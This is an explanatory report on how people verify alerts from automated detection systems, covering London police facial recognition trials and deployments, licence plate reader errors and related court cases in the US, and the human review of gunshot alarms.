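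Having two people examine every case can also add a lot of work while changing few decisions. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* compared ways of checking photographs of the back of the eye for disease. Pairs of human readers disagreed on between 0.2% and 10.3% of the images, depending on the disease and the pair. Double reading took 2.00 to 2.10 human readings per image, roughly twice the work of single reading, and at most about one image in ten needed a third opinion. Double reading did not reveal mistakes that both readers made.

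Another check is more useful if it relies on different evidence. According to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, two tests can reasonably be treated as independent only if they are based on different biology. American baggage screening partly follows this principle, as the National Research Council's *Quantifying the Risk of False Alarms with Airport Screening of Checked Baggage* describes. An officer first looks at the scanner's image of a flagged bag. If the officer can't clear the bag from the image, officers in another room inspect the suspicious object or test it for traces of explosives, and they call a bomb disposal team only if they still can't clear it. A chemical test can clear a block of cheese that looks like an explosive to both the scanner and the first officer. Similarly, calling the teacher in charge of the stage crew about the student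 with the drill could be more useful than having another analyst look at the same picture.

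## How well do police check live facial recognition alerts?

To check a live facial recognition match against other evidence, such as a passport or a fingerprint, the police have to stop the person, who may be innocent. Before the stop, the only protection against a false match is an operator who compares two pictures. The most detailed evidence on how well operators do this comes from six London trials in 2018 and 2019.

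### A deployment on Brixton Road

On May 14, 2026, the Metropolitan Police ran live facial recognition cameras on Brixton Road in south London for more than seven hours. The watchlist had 17,585 entries, and the cameras saw about 39,700 faces. The system raised an alert when a similarity score was 0.64 or more. It raised 25 alerts, about one every 18 minutes, and the force recorded all of them as true. Fifteen led to arrests, two to some other outcome and eight to no action. These figures come from the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which lists deployments up to mid-October.

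Each force draws up its own watchlist before a deployment and usually discards it afterwards. The cameras sit on a van or, at some sites, on lampposts. In the London trials, officers told the people they stopped about the alert and asked for proof of identity. They scanned the fingerprints of people who had no documents. Anyone who refused risked arrest and further checks at a police station.

### What happened to 42 alerts

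Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, describe what they saw in the control rooms and on the street. The software raised 46 alerts. They left out one repeat and three that came before officers were in position, which leaves 42:

| | Alerts | Rejected | Person lost in the crowd | Wrong person stopped | Right person stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
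| Stratford, two days | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Soho, two days | 14 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Romford, two days | 23 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Officers judged 26 of the 42 matches credible enough to act on. They stopped 22 people, and identity checks showed that 14 of them were not the person on the watchlist.

At least eight of the 42 alerts were correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 19% before officers reviewed them. This is a minimum because nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whose matches the officers rejected or the four they lost. Among the people stopped, the PPV was 36%.

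If we leave out the four lost people and assume that all 16 rejected alerts were false, the London officers approved all eight true alerts and 14 of the 30 false ones, or 47%. Their approval therefore roughly doubled the odds that an alert was correct. Approval by the imaginary operator, who approved 90% of true alarms and 10% of false ones, multiplied the odds by nine. If any of the rejected people were on the watchlist, the officers did worse than this estimate.

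They also seem to have missed their own standard, which was to approve a match only if it was more likely than not to be right. People who followed that rule and judged well would, on average, be right in at least half of the stops. But 22 stops are too few to be sure. If every match had an even chance of being right, there would be eight or fewer correct stops about one time in seven.

The officers became more skeptical over time. They acted on all of the first seven alerts, only one of which was correct. They first rejected an alert midway through the third trial, when the software matched a passer-by to a much older woman. Of the 35 alerts from that point on, they rejected 16, and seven of the 15 people they stopped were correctly matched. But the watchlists, locations and cameras changed over the same period, so experience may not be the only reason for the improvement.

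Some alerts were easy to reject. Two in Soho paired people of different genders, and one in Romford paired people of different ethnicities. Police can catch such mistakes at a glance, but a glance isn't enough to tell close lookalikes apart, which passport officers also found hard.

### Would a higher threshold have worked better?

The threshold in these trials was 0.55, as the manufacturer recommended. Fussey and Murray give the similarity score of every alert at Soho and Romford. All nine wrong stops there followed alerts that scored between 0.55 and 0.60, while six of the eight correct matches scored 0.61 or more.

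A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine wrong stops but missed two of the eight wanted people. It would have left seven eligible alerts, including one that officers rejected, and at least six of the seven would have been correct even without human review. With the lower threshold and human review, only eight of the 17 stops in Soho and Romford were correct.

This comparison makes the higher threshold look better than it should, because it is easy to choose a good threshold after seeing the results. Still, the scores may have contained information that the officers did not use well. In these trials, 0.57 and 0.63 were very different, which few people would have expected.

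### Deference and doubt in the control room

At briefings before the trials, commanders told officers that an alert alone never confirms a person's identity. But at one briefing, officers also heard the technology described as "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Fussey and Murray thought these mixed messages could undermine the human check. They found overconfidence like this mostly in the early trials, and the people operating the system held more nuanced views.

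They also saw what they call a presumption to intervene. In Romford, when the officers in the van disagreed about a match, their policy was to act on it. Sometimes they radioed a description to colleagues while they were still deciding, because a passer-by can disappear within seconds. Whenever they did, their colleagues tried to stop the person, even if the officers in the van later decided that the match was wrong. In one case, officers searched for somebody in a black coat with a fur hood on the coldest day of the winter. They didn't find the person, and the officers in the van then rejected the match.

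In Romford, officers on the street also had handheld devices that showed them the alerts, partly so that they could provide a second check. They never rejected a match that the control room had approved, and they frequently acted on matches that it had rejected or was still discussing. The devices also displayed possible matches below the 0.55 threshold. Because approval from either group was enough to have someone stopped, the second check did not protect innocent people as it could have if both groups had needed to agree.

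The officers who doubted matches weren't necessarily better judges. During one Soho trial, an officer in the van rejected a match because of an apparent age difference, but a colleague had already left to stop the man, who turned out to be wanted. In Romford, street officers stopped another wanted person whose match had been rejected in the van. They also stopped three innocent people whose matches had been rejected in the control room. If the doubters had prevailed in these five cases, the three innocent people would have been spared a stop, but the two wanted people would not have been stopped either. Officers would have made 17 stops instead of 22, and six would have been correct, for a PPV of 35%, almost the same as before.

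In *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, Fussey, Davies and Innes draw on the trials in London and South Wales. They argue that officers' discretion shapes how the technology works in practice, but that the technology also shapes their discretion. As Computer Weekly explains, an officer who recognizes a wanted person may have grounds for a stop, but with facial recognition the software makes the first match. The operator therefore starts with a suspicion and has to find a reason to drop it. The 16 rejections in London show that officers could do this, though perhaps not often enough.

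### From mostly false alerts to mostly true ones

South Wales Police, the first British force to use the technology regularly, had even worse results at first. Of 2,685 early matches, 2,451 were false, a PPV of about 9%. Critics still cite these figures, although the software that produced them is almost a decade old.

The Metropolitan Police's list for 2026 covers 295 deployments between January 6 and October 16, with about 4.65 million faces and 2,878 alerts. The force recorded only 17 of these alerts as false, or about one for every 270,000 faces. By its own count, more than 99% of the alerts were correct. A few rows in the list don't add up, so the totals are approximate, but small errors don't change these rates much.

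This improvement came even though the watchlists grew much longer. They had 306 to 2,401 entries in the trials that Fussey and Murray observed, and about 17,000 to 19,000 for most of 2026. A longer list gives each innocent passer-by more people to resemble, so false alerts should increase roughly in proportion to its length. Better software presumably explains much of the improvement, and the threshold has also risen from 0.55 to 0.64.

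The higher threshold probably makes the system miss more wanted people. Only three of the eight correct matches in the trials scored 0.64 or more. Current software may give the same faces higher scores, so today's system doesn't necessarily miss five wanted people out of eight, and the actual number is unknown.

The British Transport Police, which polices the railways, got very different results with software from the same company, NEC. According to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, the force scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations between February and July 2026. The system raised one alert, which was false. The trial took nearly 100 hours of police time and cost more than £320,000. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) had already called the trial a failure in June, after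 about 330,000 faces had been scanned.

Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, scanned a similar number of people. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports more than 470,000 passers-by and 173 arrests there in six months. False alerts can't explain the difference in arrests, because the railway cameras' rate of one in 500,000 is even lower than the rate the Metropolitan Police record across London. The railway cameras didn't identify anyone who was wanted. Perhaps few of the people on the watchlist used those stations, or some saw the signs and took another route.

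### What counts as a true alert?

The Metropolitan Police divide both true and false alerts into "confirmed" and "unconfirmed", without defining these terms in their list. In 2026 they recorded all 49 unconfirmed alerts as true. If "unconfirmed" means, as seems likely, that nobody established the person's identity, some of the 49 may have been mistakes. If all of them were, the system would have raised 66 false alerts, or one for every 70,000 faces, and its PPV would still be almost 98%.

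The force also recorded "no action" for 1,051 alerts, more than a third of the total. These include at least some false alerts, but the great majority must be alerts that the force counts as true. Some probably concerned people who were obeying court restrictions, so officers had no reason to arrest them. In other cases the watchlist may have been out of date, as it was for one man in Romford whose case the courts had already dealt with. Fussey and Murray counted him as a correct match because the software had recognized him.

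Arrests are not a reliable measure of correct alerts either. In Soho, officers stopped a man whom the software had wrongly matched to somebody else, then arrested him because he was wanted for another offense.

The dispute over whether to divide errors by alerts or by faces goes back at least to 2018, when Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, claimed that 98% of police matches were false. The evaluators of the South Wales trials used a third method, in which a match is false if the operator judges it to be false. By that definition, 38% of the alerts in the London trials were false, and the 14 wrong stops don't count as errors. This method can't measure how well operators perform, because their judgments are correct by definition.

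Fussey and Murray counted a match as correct or incorrect only after an identity check. This is the most careful approach, but it leaves out every alert that the operator rejected, including any that were correct.

### Why few false alerts don't prove that operators catch them

The low number of false alerts results from the software and its threshold, and it would be just as low if the operators approved every alert. Judging the operators requires knowing how many of the false alerts they stopped.

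The only recent figures cover ten false alerts, which the Metropolitan Police recorded in the year to September 2025. Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that four of the people flagged were not stopped, while officers spoke briefly to the other six. So 60% of the known false alerts led to an encounter with the police, compared with about 47% in the early trials. Ten cases are too few to show that operators have become worse, but they provide no evidence of improvement either. Some of the four may also have avoided a stop only because officers lost sight of them.

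The remaining mistakes are hard to catch, partly because only very close lookalikes set off a false alert at a high threshold. Operators also have to find a rare innocent person among true matches, much as the airport screeners had to find rare bombs among harmless bags. In 2026 there was about one recorded false alert for every 17 deployments, which produced about 170 alerts. An operator who approved every match without looking would be right more than 99% of the time, so there is little to keep operators alert to the exceptions.

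Workload is probably not the main problem. The average deployment in 2026 produced about ten alerts over several hours, so an operator could usually examine each one before the next arrived. But alerts can come in clusters. In Romford, three arrived within four minutes, and the van's team was too small to deal with the second while still handling the first.

Training could help operators take the rare false alert seriously, but an audit by Britain's data protection regulator found gaps in the Met Police's training on live facial recognition. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*, the force did not refresh this training or officially record how many staff had completed it. The auditors still rated the force "reasonable" overall, and none of their urgent recommendations concerned the live system.

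The force could test its operators by inserting known lookalikes into the stream of alerts. During the trials, it added pictures of police officers and staff to a separate watchlist and had those people walk past the cameras. This measured how often the software recognizes people on the list, but not whether operators notice when it flags someone who isn't on it.

### Do errors affect some groups more than others?

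BBC News reported that the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025, eight of whom were black. Even if half of all passers-by had been black, eight or more of the ten would be black by chance only about one time in 18. The software may handle black faces badly, but there are other possible explanations. If many people on the watchlist are black, black passers-by have more potential lookalikes on it. The force may also place its cameras in areas where more black people live.

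Controlled tests can separate these explanations. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested software that Essex Police plan to use. It reused video from 2022 of 401 volunteers walking past police cameras in London among ordinary crowds. The researchers compared the faces with watchlists that included up to about 180,000 police custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, black and white people and equal numbers of men and women.

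At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, the software recognized 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. Black men had the highest hit rate, at 94%, and white men the lowest, at 86%. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Hit rates varied slightly more by location and day than by ethnicity or gender, from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus.

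The results for false alerts depended on the threshold:

| Threshold | False alerts | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | More than 1 in 1,000 for the worst-affected group, with 18,000 people on the watchlist | Statistically significant |
| 55 | About 1 in 5,700 overall, with the same watchlist | Too few false alerts to tell |
| 61 or higher | None | None observed |

The laboratory judged the software fair at thresholds of 55 and 63, but not at 50 with a watchlist of 18,000. This supports the view that a high threshold protects everyone, including the groups most at risk of false alerts, but the evidence at 55 is weak. At that threshold, even with the largest watchlist, only three volunteers set off a false alert: an Asian man, a black woman and a black man. That is far too few to show that the software treats all groups equally. The estimate of 1 in 5,700 is based on the same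 three people, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

At that rate, a million passers-by would produce about 175 false alerts. A force that chose this software and a threshold of 55 would therefore depend on its operators much more than the Metropolitan Police now do. Scores from different companies' software aren't comparable, so a threshold of 55 in Corsight's software isn't equivalent to 0.55 in NEC's. The laboratory's study left out the operators' checks, so it doesn't show whether they would reduce or increase a difference between groups.

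### The case for the cameras

The police have a strong argument based on arrests. The 2026 list includes 1,496 arrests, or about 88 for each recorded false alert. Over the weekend of Notting Hill Carnival, cameras at four sites in the area scanned about 293,000 faces, and officers arrested 129 people and recorded one false alert. Officers probably could not have found so many wanted people in such crowds by memory alone.

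Many of the offenses are serious. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) says that more than a quarter of the 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 were of people involved in violence against women and girls. These included suspects in cases of rape, strangulation and domestic abuse.

A comparison of harms also favors the police if it includes only the people the system flags. Even if all 49 unconfirmed alerts were false, there would be more than 40 correct alerts for each mistaken one. Stopping people would then be justified even if a mistaken stop were 40 times as harmful as missing someone on the watchlist. But this calculation leaves out the loss of privacy for the millions of people whose faces the cameras scan, and it assumes that every correct alert is useful, although more than a third of alerts lead to no action.

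It is less clear whether the cameras reduce crime. During the Croydon pilot, crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same period a year earlier, according to police figures in Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Crime may have fallen for other reasons, so a comparison with similar areas without cameras would be more convincing.

It is also unclear how many of these people the police would have found anyway, or what else the officers could have done with the time. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, argues that unless the force publishes the full costs of the technology, it can't prove that the technology makes Londoners safer than other methods would. She wants the force to stop using it immediately. Her request for the figures is reasonable, but their absence doesn't seem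 enough to justify an immediate stop.

### Bridges, Thompson and the courts

The first major British case was brought in South Wales by Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who believed that police cameras had scanned his face at least twice, once at a protest against the arms trade. He lost at first but won in the Court of Appeal in 2020. Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today's judgment* explains that the court found too few limits on where the police could use the cameras and whom they could put on watchlists. The court also ruled that the force had not done enough to guard against racial and gender bias, according to *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026). But it accepted that a force's own policies could in principle provide a sufficient legal basis, so other forces could continue if they wrote better policies.

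Unlike Bridges, who had objected to being scanned, Shaun Thompson was stopped because the software wrongly matched him to his brother. In February 2024, police stopped Thompson outside London Bridge station and told him he was wanted. He was on his way home from volunteering with a group that tries to keep teenagers away from knife crime.

An operator could hardly be expected to notice this from two pictures. The identity check on the street should have corrected the error, but it took about 30 minutes, during which officers tried to take Thompson's fingerprints. He says that his bank cards and passport weren't enough to convince them that the software was wrong. According to Ball, photos of the passport on Thompson's phone eventually convinced them. The officers had some reason for caution, since documents can be forged or borrowed. But they would probably have let him go sooner if they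 had doubted the match as much as the documents.

The Metropolitan Police often point out that no false alert in 2025 led to an arrest. A stop like Thompson's, which took place before 2025, would not count as an arrest, even though he was unable to leave for half an hour and says that officers threatened to arrest him.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in the High Court and lost in April 2026. The two judges found that the policy was clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions and had "adequate safeguards against abuse", according to Eastern Eye's *London police win court battle over live facial recognition*. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* also quotes the court as saying that the claimants had only "faintly asserted" a risk of racial discrimination. The judgment allows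 the force to use the technology under its current policy, but it does not establish how often operators catch a false match.

The case still had some effect. Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn't over* reports that the force paid Thompson a settlement. In September 2024, after he had begun legal action, it also stopped using three broad categories to add people to its watchlists: victims of crime, associates of wanted people and people "at risk of harm". Thompson has said that he will appeal. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government plans a specific law on police facial recognition and a regulator that could pause deployments.

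## What do officers verify when a license plate reader raises an alert?

Comparing two license plates is much easier than comparing two faces. An officer close enough to read a plate can tell almost for certain whether it matches the one in the alert, and so can reliably catch a camera's misreading. But a matching plate doesn't show that the alert is right. The hot list entry may contain an error, or describe a stolen car that its owner got back weeks ago. Even if the entry is correct, the driver may have nothing to do with the crime.

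### What each check can catch

A revised Oakland police policy, printed in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026), requires officers to confirm that the plate's characters match and that the car's make, model and color do too. They must also check the alert through the state's police computer network. An alert alone allows them only to follow the car.

The computer check matters because plate readers use copies of the hot lists. Oakland's system downloads the general lists at least once a day, so an entry that another agency cancels in the morning may still cause alerts that afternoon.

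| What is wrong | Reading the plate on the car | Looking up that plate in the live database | Comparing make, model and color |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera misread a character | Catches it | Catches it | Usually catches it |
| An agency canceled the entry after the last download | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
| The owner has the car back, but nobody canceled the entry | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
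| A thief put stolen plates on an innocent person's car | Misses it | Misses it | Shows a mismatch, but can't show who switched the plates |

If an owner has recovered a stolen car but its entry is still active, all three checks confirm the alert. The officer can learn of the recovery only by asking someone, such as the owner or the agency that made the entry.

When a car doesn't match its plate, officers can't tell from the mismatch whether the driver is a thief or a victim. Car thieves put other people's plates on the cars they steal, so officers have good reason to investigate. But San Francisco Download (2026) reports that police in Hayward, California, stopped 65-year-old Ann Nomura at gunpoint because somebody had replaced her plates with stolen ones linked to a crime.

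Sometimes the police have no plate to compare. In November 2025, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking and arrested Hugo Parra, who was riding in a car that roughly matched the description. Ars Technica's *Man jailed for a month* (2026) reports on his lawsuit, in which he claims that the police should have known from the camera image's timestamp that it showed a different car.

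### A misread digit in Toledo

On April 11, 2024, a camera from Flock Safety, a company that says it operates in 7,000 American cities, misread the plate of a red Dodge pickup in Toledo, Ohio. According to MotorBiscuit's *Dodge Ram License Plate Misread by Flock AI*, the software read a 7 as a 2. The resulting number belonged to a stolen vehicle, which Atlanta Black Star describes as a tan Chevrolet Malibu. A police officer stopped the pickup and released a dog on the driver, Brandon Upchurch, who had done nothing wrong.

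The officer could have caught the mistake by reading the plate or noticing that the pickup wasn't a tan Malibu. The local television station WTOL reported that the police department reprimanded him for failing to "visually verify" the plate but found that his use of the dog was within its guidelines. An account posted with the body-camera video, *Albion and Hood K-9 Contact 04/11/2024*, acknowledges the misread but says that Upchurch did not fully comply with orders.

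Upchurch's side gives an account that is more damaging to the officer. According to New York Beacon's version, he read the pickup's number to a dispatcher, who told him that it wasn't the stolen one, and he called for backup anyway. If so, he disregarded the result of the check. The case ended in a settlement, which da Costa puts at $35,000 in *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap*. Some details remain uncertain. News reports give the two plate numbers as JLL 7637 and JLL 7362, which differ in three digits, and that doesn't fit the account of a single misread 7.

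### An incomplete entry from Los Angeles County

*How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over 'Stolen' Plates* (Feder, 2026) describes a police stop that began with a typing error. In late June 2026, car journalist Joel Feder was test-driving a manufacturer-owned Range Rover when four police cars boxed him and his wife in outside a store in Plymouth, Minnesota. The police had been following the car through Flock's cameras for days.

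The error began when somebody misplaced the New Jersey plate 34 03 DTM from another of the manufacturer's cars at a photo shoot in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department entered it as 34 DTM, and as stolen instead of lost, according to Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working*. The entry went into the FBI's national database, which supplies lists to police forces and plate readers across the country. Feder's plate was 34 10 DTM. New Jersey prints the middle digits of such plates much smaller than the rest, and Flock's system treated his plate as a match for 34 DTM.

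The photograph on an officer's phone clearly showed the 10, so a careful comparison with the entry would have revealed two extra digits, although somebody looking for 34 DTM could understandably think they had found it. This list error was a lucky one because officers could have caught it by reading the plate. If the sheriff's department had instead mistyped the lost plate as 34 10 DTM, Feder's plate would have matched the entry, and reading it would not have exposed the mistake.

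The officers also looked up the car's identification number, which came back clean, but they thought the plates alone might be stolen. A phone call to the manufacturer settled the matter about an hour after the stop began.

The Plymouth police could not correct the entry because only the agency that makes an entry in the national database can change it. Pickup Truck + SUV Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026) is another journalist's account of a later stop. Police stopped Tim Esterdahl in a Range Rover with the plate 34 08 DTM. He already knew about Feder's case and could explain the problem, but the car's identification number wasn't in the officer's computer because the manufacturer had never sold the car.

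The television station FOX 9 attributed Feder's stop to a license plate reader error. Flock disagrees. Its spokesman told Feder that people had asked the system to find 34 DTM and that it had found it. That description omits that the system ignored two of a plate's seven characters. If it had read all seven and required an exact match, neither journalist would have set off an alert. But the sheriff's department made the original mistake, which no camera could have corrected.

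In The Drive's *Flock's CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*, Garrett Langley, the company's head, blames the national database for having no way to receive corrections. A police force can suppress alerts for a plate in Flock's system, but only for itself, so officers in the next town will still get them. Langley suggests letting any force challenge an entry, which would disappear unless the agency that made it objected within a day or a week. He also wants entries to expire after a week or a month unless an investigator renews them.

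The proposal for challenges seems sensible because it would have let Plymouth protect drivers in other states. Automatic expiry has a clearer drawback, since investigators would sometimes forget to renew an entry, and a car that was still stolen would then pass the cameras without an alert.

### What the Los Angeles review counted

Feder's case was unusual, but out-of-date entries are fairly common. In July 2026, the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General published a review of the police department's plate readers covering August and September 2025. The department's cameras read plates 210,568,103 times in those two months. The cameras that Axon had supplied for about 1,500 patrol cars raised about 50,180 alerts. These alerts concerned 5,911 different plates, and many were duplicates because several patrol cars at one scene may scan the same plate.

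Dividing the alerts by the reads wouldn't give a meaningful rate, because the reads appear to come from all the department's cameras, including those on poles and car roofs, while the alerts come only from Axon's in-car system.

| What officers recorded or the review found | Number |
|---|---|
| "No action taken", or nothing entered | 4,575 |
| Plate correct, but the recorded action inaccurate | 1,182 |
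| Plate correct, but the vehicle not stolen | 161 |
| Stolen vehicles recovered | 337 |
| Stolen plates found on vehicles not reported stolen | 24 |
| Stops that led to arrests | 68 |

These categories overlap, and the first three alone add up to slightly more than 5,911. Axon's software lets an officer choose only one outcome and records "no action taken" if the officer chooses none. A driver whom officers stopped and released could therefore appear in the data as someone they never approached. The Inspector General warns that the data are not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did.

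The review counts alerts, not stops, so it doesn't show that the department pulled over 161 innocent people, as 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reported. Officers presumably stopped some of the drivers, but they could have learned that others were innocent by looking up the listing or calling the station. The number of innocent drivers stopped could be lower than 161, or higher if officers failed to record some stops.

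The article also says that officers often don't verify alerts before a stop, but the review doesn't measure how often they do. The article presents the 161 cases as part of the reason the department let its contract with Flock expire, although the alerts came through Axon's cameras. Changing suppliers wouldn't solve this problem if the new cameras used the same hot lists.

The Los Angeles figures of 161 and 337 suggest that officers dealt with roughly one alert about a car that wasn't stolen for every two stolen cars they recovered. Checking the plate would not have caught these mistakes, since officers confirmed that the cameras had read all 161 plates correctly. Some people quote an error rate of 32.3% for the system, which is 161 divided by the sum of 161 and 337. That is not the cameras' error rate. It is also not the share of alerts that were wrong, because nobody knows how many of the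 vehicles in the "no action taken" group were stolen.

In a response to the review, quoted by 404 Media, the department said that such cases generally result from delays outside its control, such as when another police force or an owner is slow to clear a plate. The Inspector General also mentions delays in updating records, but neither breaks down the 161. Entries stay on the state's list until the agency that made them removes them. The sheriff's entries on its own list do not expire automatically, while those that Los Angeles police officers add by hand expire after three days. A police department unit adds and removes the department's own stolen-car entries day and night, so some of the outdated entries may have been the department's.

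Outdated entries can be dangerous because of how officers respond to them. In 46 of the 68 stops that led to arrests, officers used "high-risk" tactics, which generally means calling for backup, drawing their weapons and ordering people out of the car. The review doesn't include how often officers used these tactics on drivers whose cars turned out not to be stolen.

### Does an unverified alert justify a stop?

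The best-known American case on this question began in San Francisco in 2009, when a plate reader wrongly identified Denise Green's Lexus as stolen. According to *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, a sergeant ordered a high-risk stop without visually confirming the plate. Officers held Green at gunpoint, handcuffed her and forced her to her knees. They detained her for up to 20 minutes, until they ran her plate and discovered the mistake.

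A lower court had ruled for the police. According to the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, the judge thought the sergeant had reasonably assumed that a colleague had checked the plate. The Ninth Circuit reversed the decision, holding that a jury could reasonably disagree about whether the police had enough suspicion to stop Green, whether the detention amounted to an arrest without sufficient cause, and whether they used excessive force. Techdirt's *Another Bogus Hit From A License Plate Reader* (2014) quotes the judges' remark that nobody disputed that the readers sometimes misread plates.

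The EFF, a digital rights group, concluded that an alert without human verification isn't enough to pull someone over. The ruling was narrower: it sent Green's claims to a jury and did not declare every such stop illegal. Still, a police force that lets officers skip verification now risks losing a jury trial, which is a strong reason to require it.

A later Ninth Circuit decision, *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024), matters more for list errors. The court held that officers can be liable for a high-risk stop based only on reasonable suspicion that a car is stolen, and it considered this clearly established by earlier cases, including Green's. So an officer who has checked the plate may be entitled to stop the car but still be liable for doing it at gunpoint. This protects drivers against errors that no plate check can catch, but the court's rulings don't bind courts in Ohio or Minnesota,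 where police stopped Upchurch and Feder.

### Why Oakland switches off most of its alerts

Large systems raise more alerts than officers have time to check carefully. The Oakland police department told the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission in its annual report that its 290 Flock cameras read plates 638,747,333 times in 2025 and raised 1,099,837 alerts. That is about 3,000 alerts a day, or two a minute. Many must be for the same cars, because a listed car can set off an alert at every camera it passes.

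| Type of alert, 2025 | Number | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen plate | 620,331 | 1,700 |
| Stolen vehicle | 33,235 | 91 |
| Vehicle linked to a felony | 3,779 | 10 |
| Oakland's own custom list | 111,587 | 306 |
| Other agencies' custom lists | 330,905 | 907 |

The report mixes up some figures for 2024 and 2025, but those in the table add up exactly to its total for 2025.

Alerts for stolen plates and stolen vehicles make up 59% of the total, but the department has left them switched off because it doesn't have enough officers to respond. It says Flock is working on a way to turn them on only when officers are less busy. When a felony alert arrives, the police announce it by radio or email, and officers go to the area to look for the car.

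Given the cry-wolf effect, switching off whole categories of alerts is probably better than sending officers two alerts a minute and expecting them to take each one seriously. But Oakland switches off alerts for both stolen plates and stolen vehicles, which are very different categories. Stolen vehicles cause only about one alert for every 19 that stolen plates cause, and stolen-vehicle alerts can be useful, as the 337 recoveries in Los Angeles show. If Oakland switched off only the stolen-plate alerts, officers would get about 91 more alerts a day than they do now. Even that may be too many for a busy department, though some would be repeated sightings of the same car, so officers would have fewer separate checks to make.

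The police also logged 425 successes with the cameras in 2025, including 162 arrests. Dividing the successes by the number of alerts would not give a valid estimate of PPV, because many successes came from searching stored images after a crime.

### How accurate are Flock's cameras?

Flock has claimed accuracy rates from 93% to 99% at various times, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. The figures seem to measure different things. The Institute for Justice (2026), a public-interest law firm that collects cases of wrongful stops, says Flock gives 93% as the share of plates its cameras capture. A camera that fails to capture a plate doesn't send the police after an innocent driver.

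The 99% figure is a "success rate" that Feder says appears all over Flock's website. When he asked Langley about it, Langley neither confirmed nor defined it. APH Networks' *Flock’s AI Cameras May Have Misread Over 70% of License Plates* explains that two other figures, 96% and 92%, describe how well the cameras count vehicles and sort them into types, not how well they read plates.

Police in Roseville, California, examined 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024 and found that the camera had misread the plate in 71% of them, according to *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, a blog post by the public relations firm Red Banyan. Some of the 29% that were read correctly may have involved outdated entries.

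Even very accurate cameras can produce this result because wanted cars are rare. Suppose cameras read a million plates and get 99% of them right, and four of the cars are wanted. The cameras will probably read those four plates correctly, but they will misread 10,000 others. If one misread in 1,000 happens to match a plate on the hot list, the cameras raise ten false alerts and four true ones, so 71% of the alerts are misreads.

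Almost all misread plates would match nothing on a hot list, so nobody would receive an alert. Critics sometimes overlook this. Flock's cameras make about 20 billion reads a month, and Jalopnik calculated that a 1% error rate would mean 200 million mistakes. That may be the number of misreads, but far fewer would cause an alert.

In Flock's defense, Langley says that the system stores doubtful reads but doesn't send an alert if its confidence in even one character is too low, for example only 80% that a letter is an R. He doesn't say what confidence level it requires. He also says that officers question fewer than one alert in a million. Flock's website gives a different figure, nine in a million, which the magazine of ASIS International, an association of security professionals, could not verify.

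Both figures depend on officers reporting mistakes. An officer who sees that a plate doesn't match can drive on, and in Los Angeles many officers evidently recorded nothing. The Roseville police went back through the alerts and found about 1,000 misreads in one city. Flock may have improved its software since 2024, and a rule against uncertain reads should help. But the software can also assign high confidence to a wrong read, especially if a camera repeatedly captures the same plate under similar conditions. One Roseville driver complained that the cameras kept reporting his car as stolen because they read a 9 on his plate as an 8.

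## Does screening gun alarms before police are sent prevent needless armed responses?

A patrol officer can compare a license plate with an alert before stopping the car, but officers responding to a report of gunfire or of a student with a gun can check almost nothing until they arrive, already expecting to meet someone armed. Companies that sell gunshot and gun detectors therefore offer to have people review alarms before police are alerted. This prevents needless armed responses only if the reviewers are right and everyone else follows their decision. In Baltimore County in October 2025, reviewers correctly canceled an alarm, but police pointed guns at a group of teenagers about 17 minutes later.

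### How a gunshot alert reaches the police

ShotSpotter, a system sold by the California company SoundThinking, uses microphones on rooftops and lampposts to locate gunfire. Sound travels about 343 meters a second, so a microphone 343 meters farther from a shot picks it up one second later. The delay between two microphones places the shot somewhere on a hyperbola. A third microphone gives a second curve, and the shot came from roughly where the two cross.

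Software then classifies the bang as gunfire or something else, such as fireworks, and a reviewer at the company listens to the recording. If the reviewer thinks it is gunfire, the police get an alert with the location. The company aims to finish all this within 60 seconds. *Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech* (Associated Press, 2023) reports that reviewers can overrule the software. Their guidance has them look at the shape of the sound wave, which for a gunshot should resemble a Christmas tree lying on its side, and at which microphones picked up the sound.

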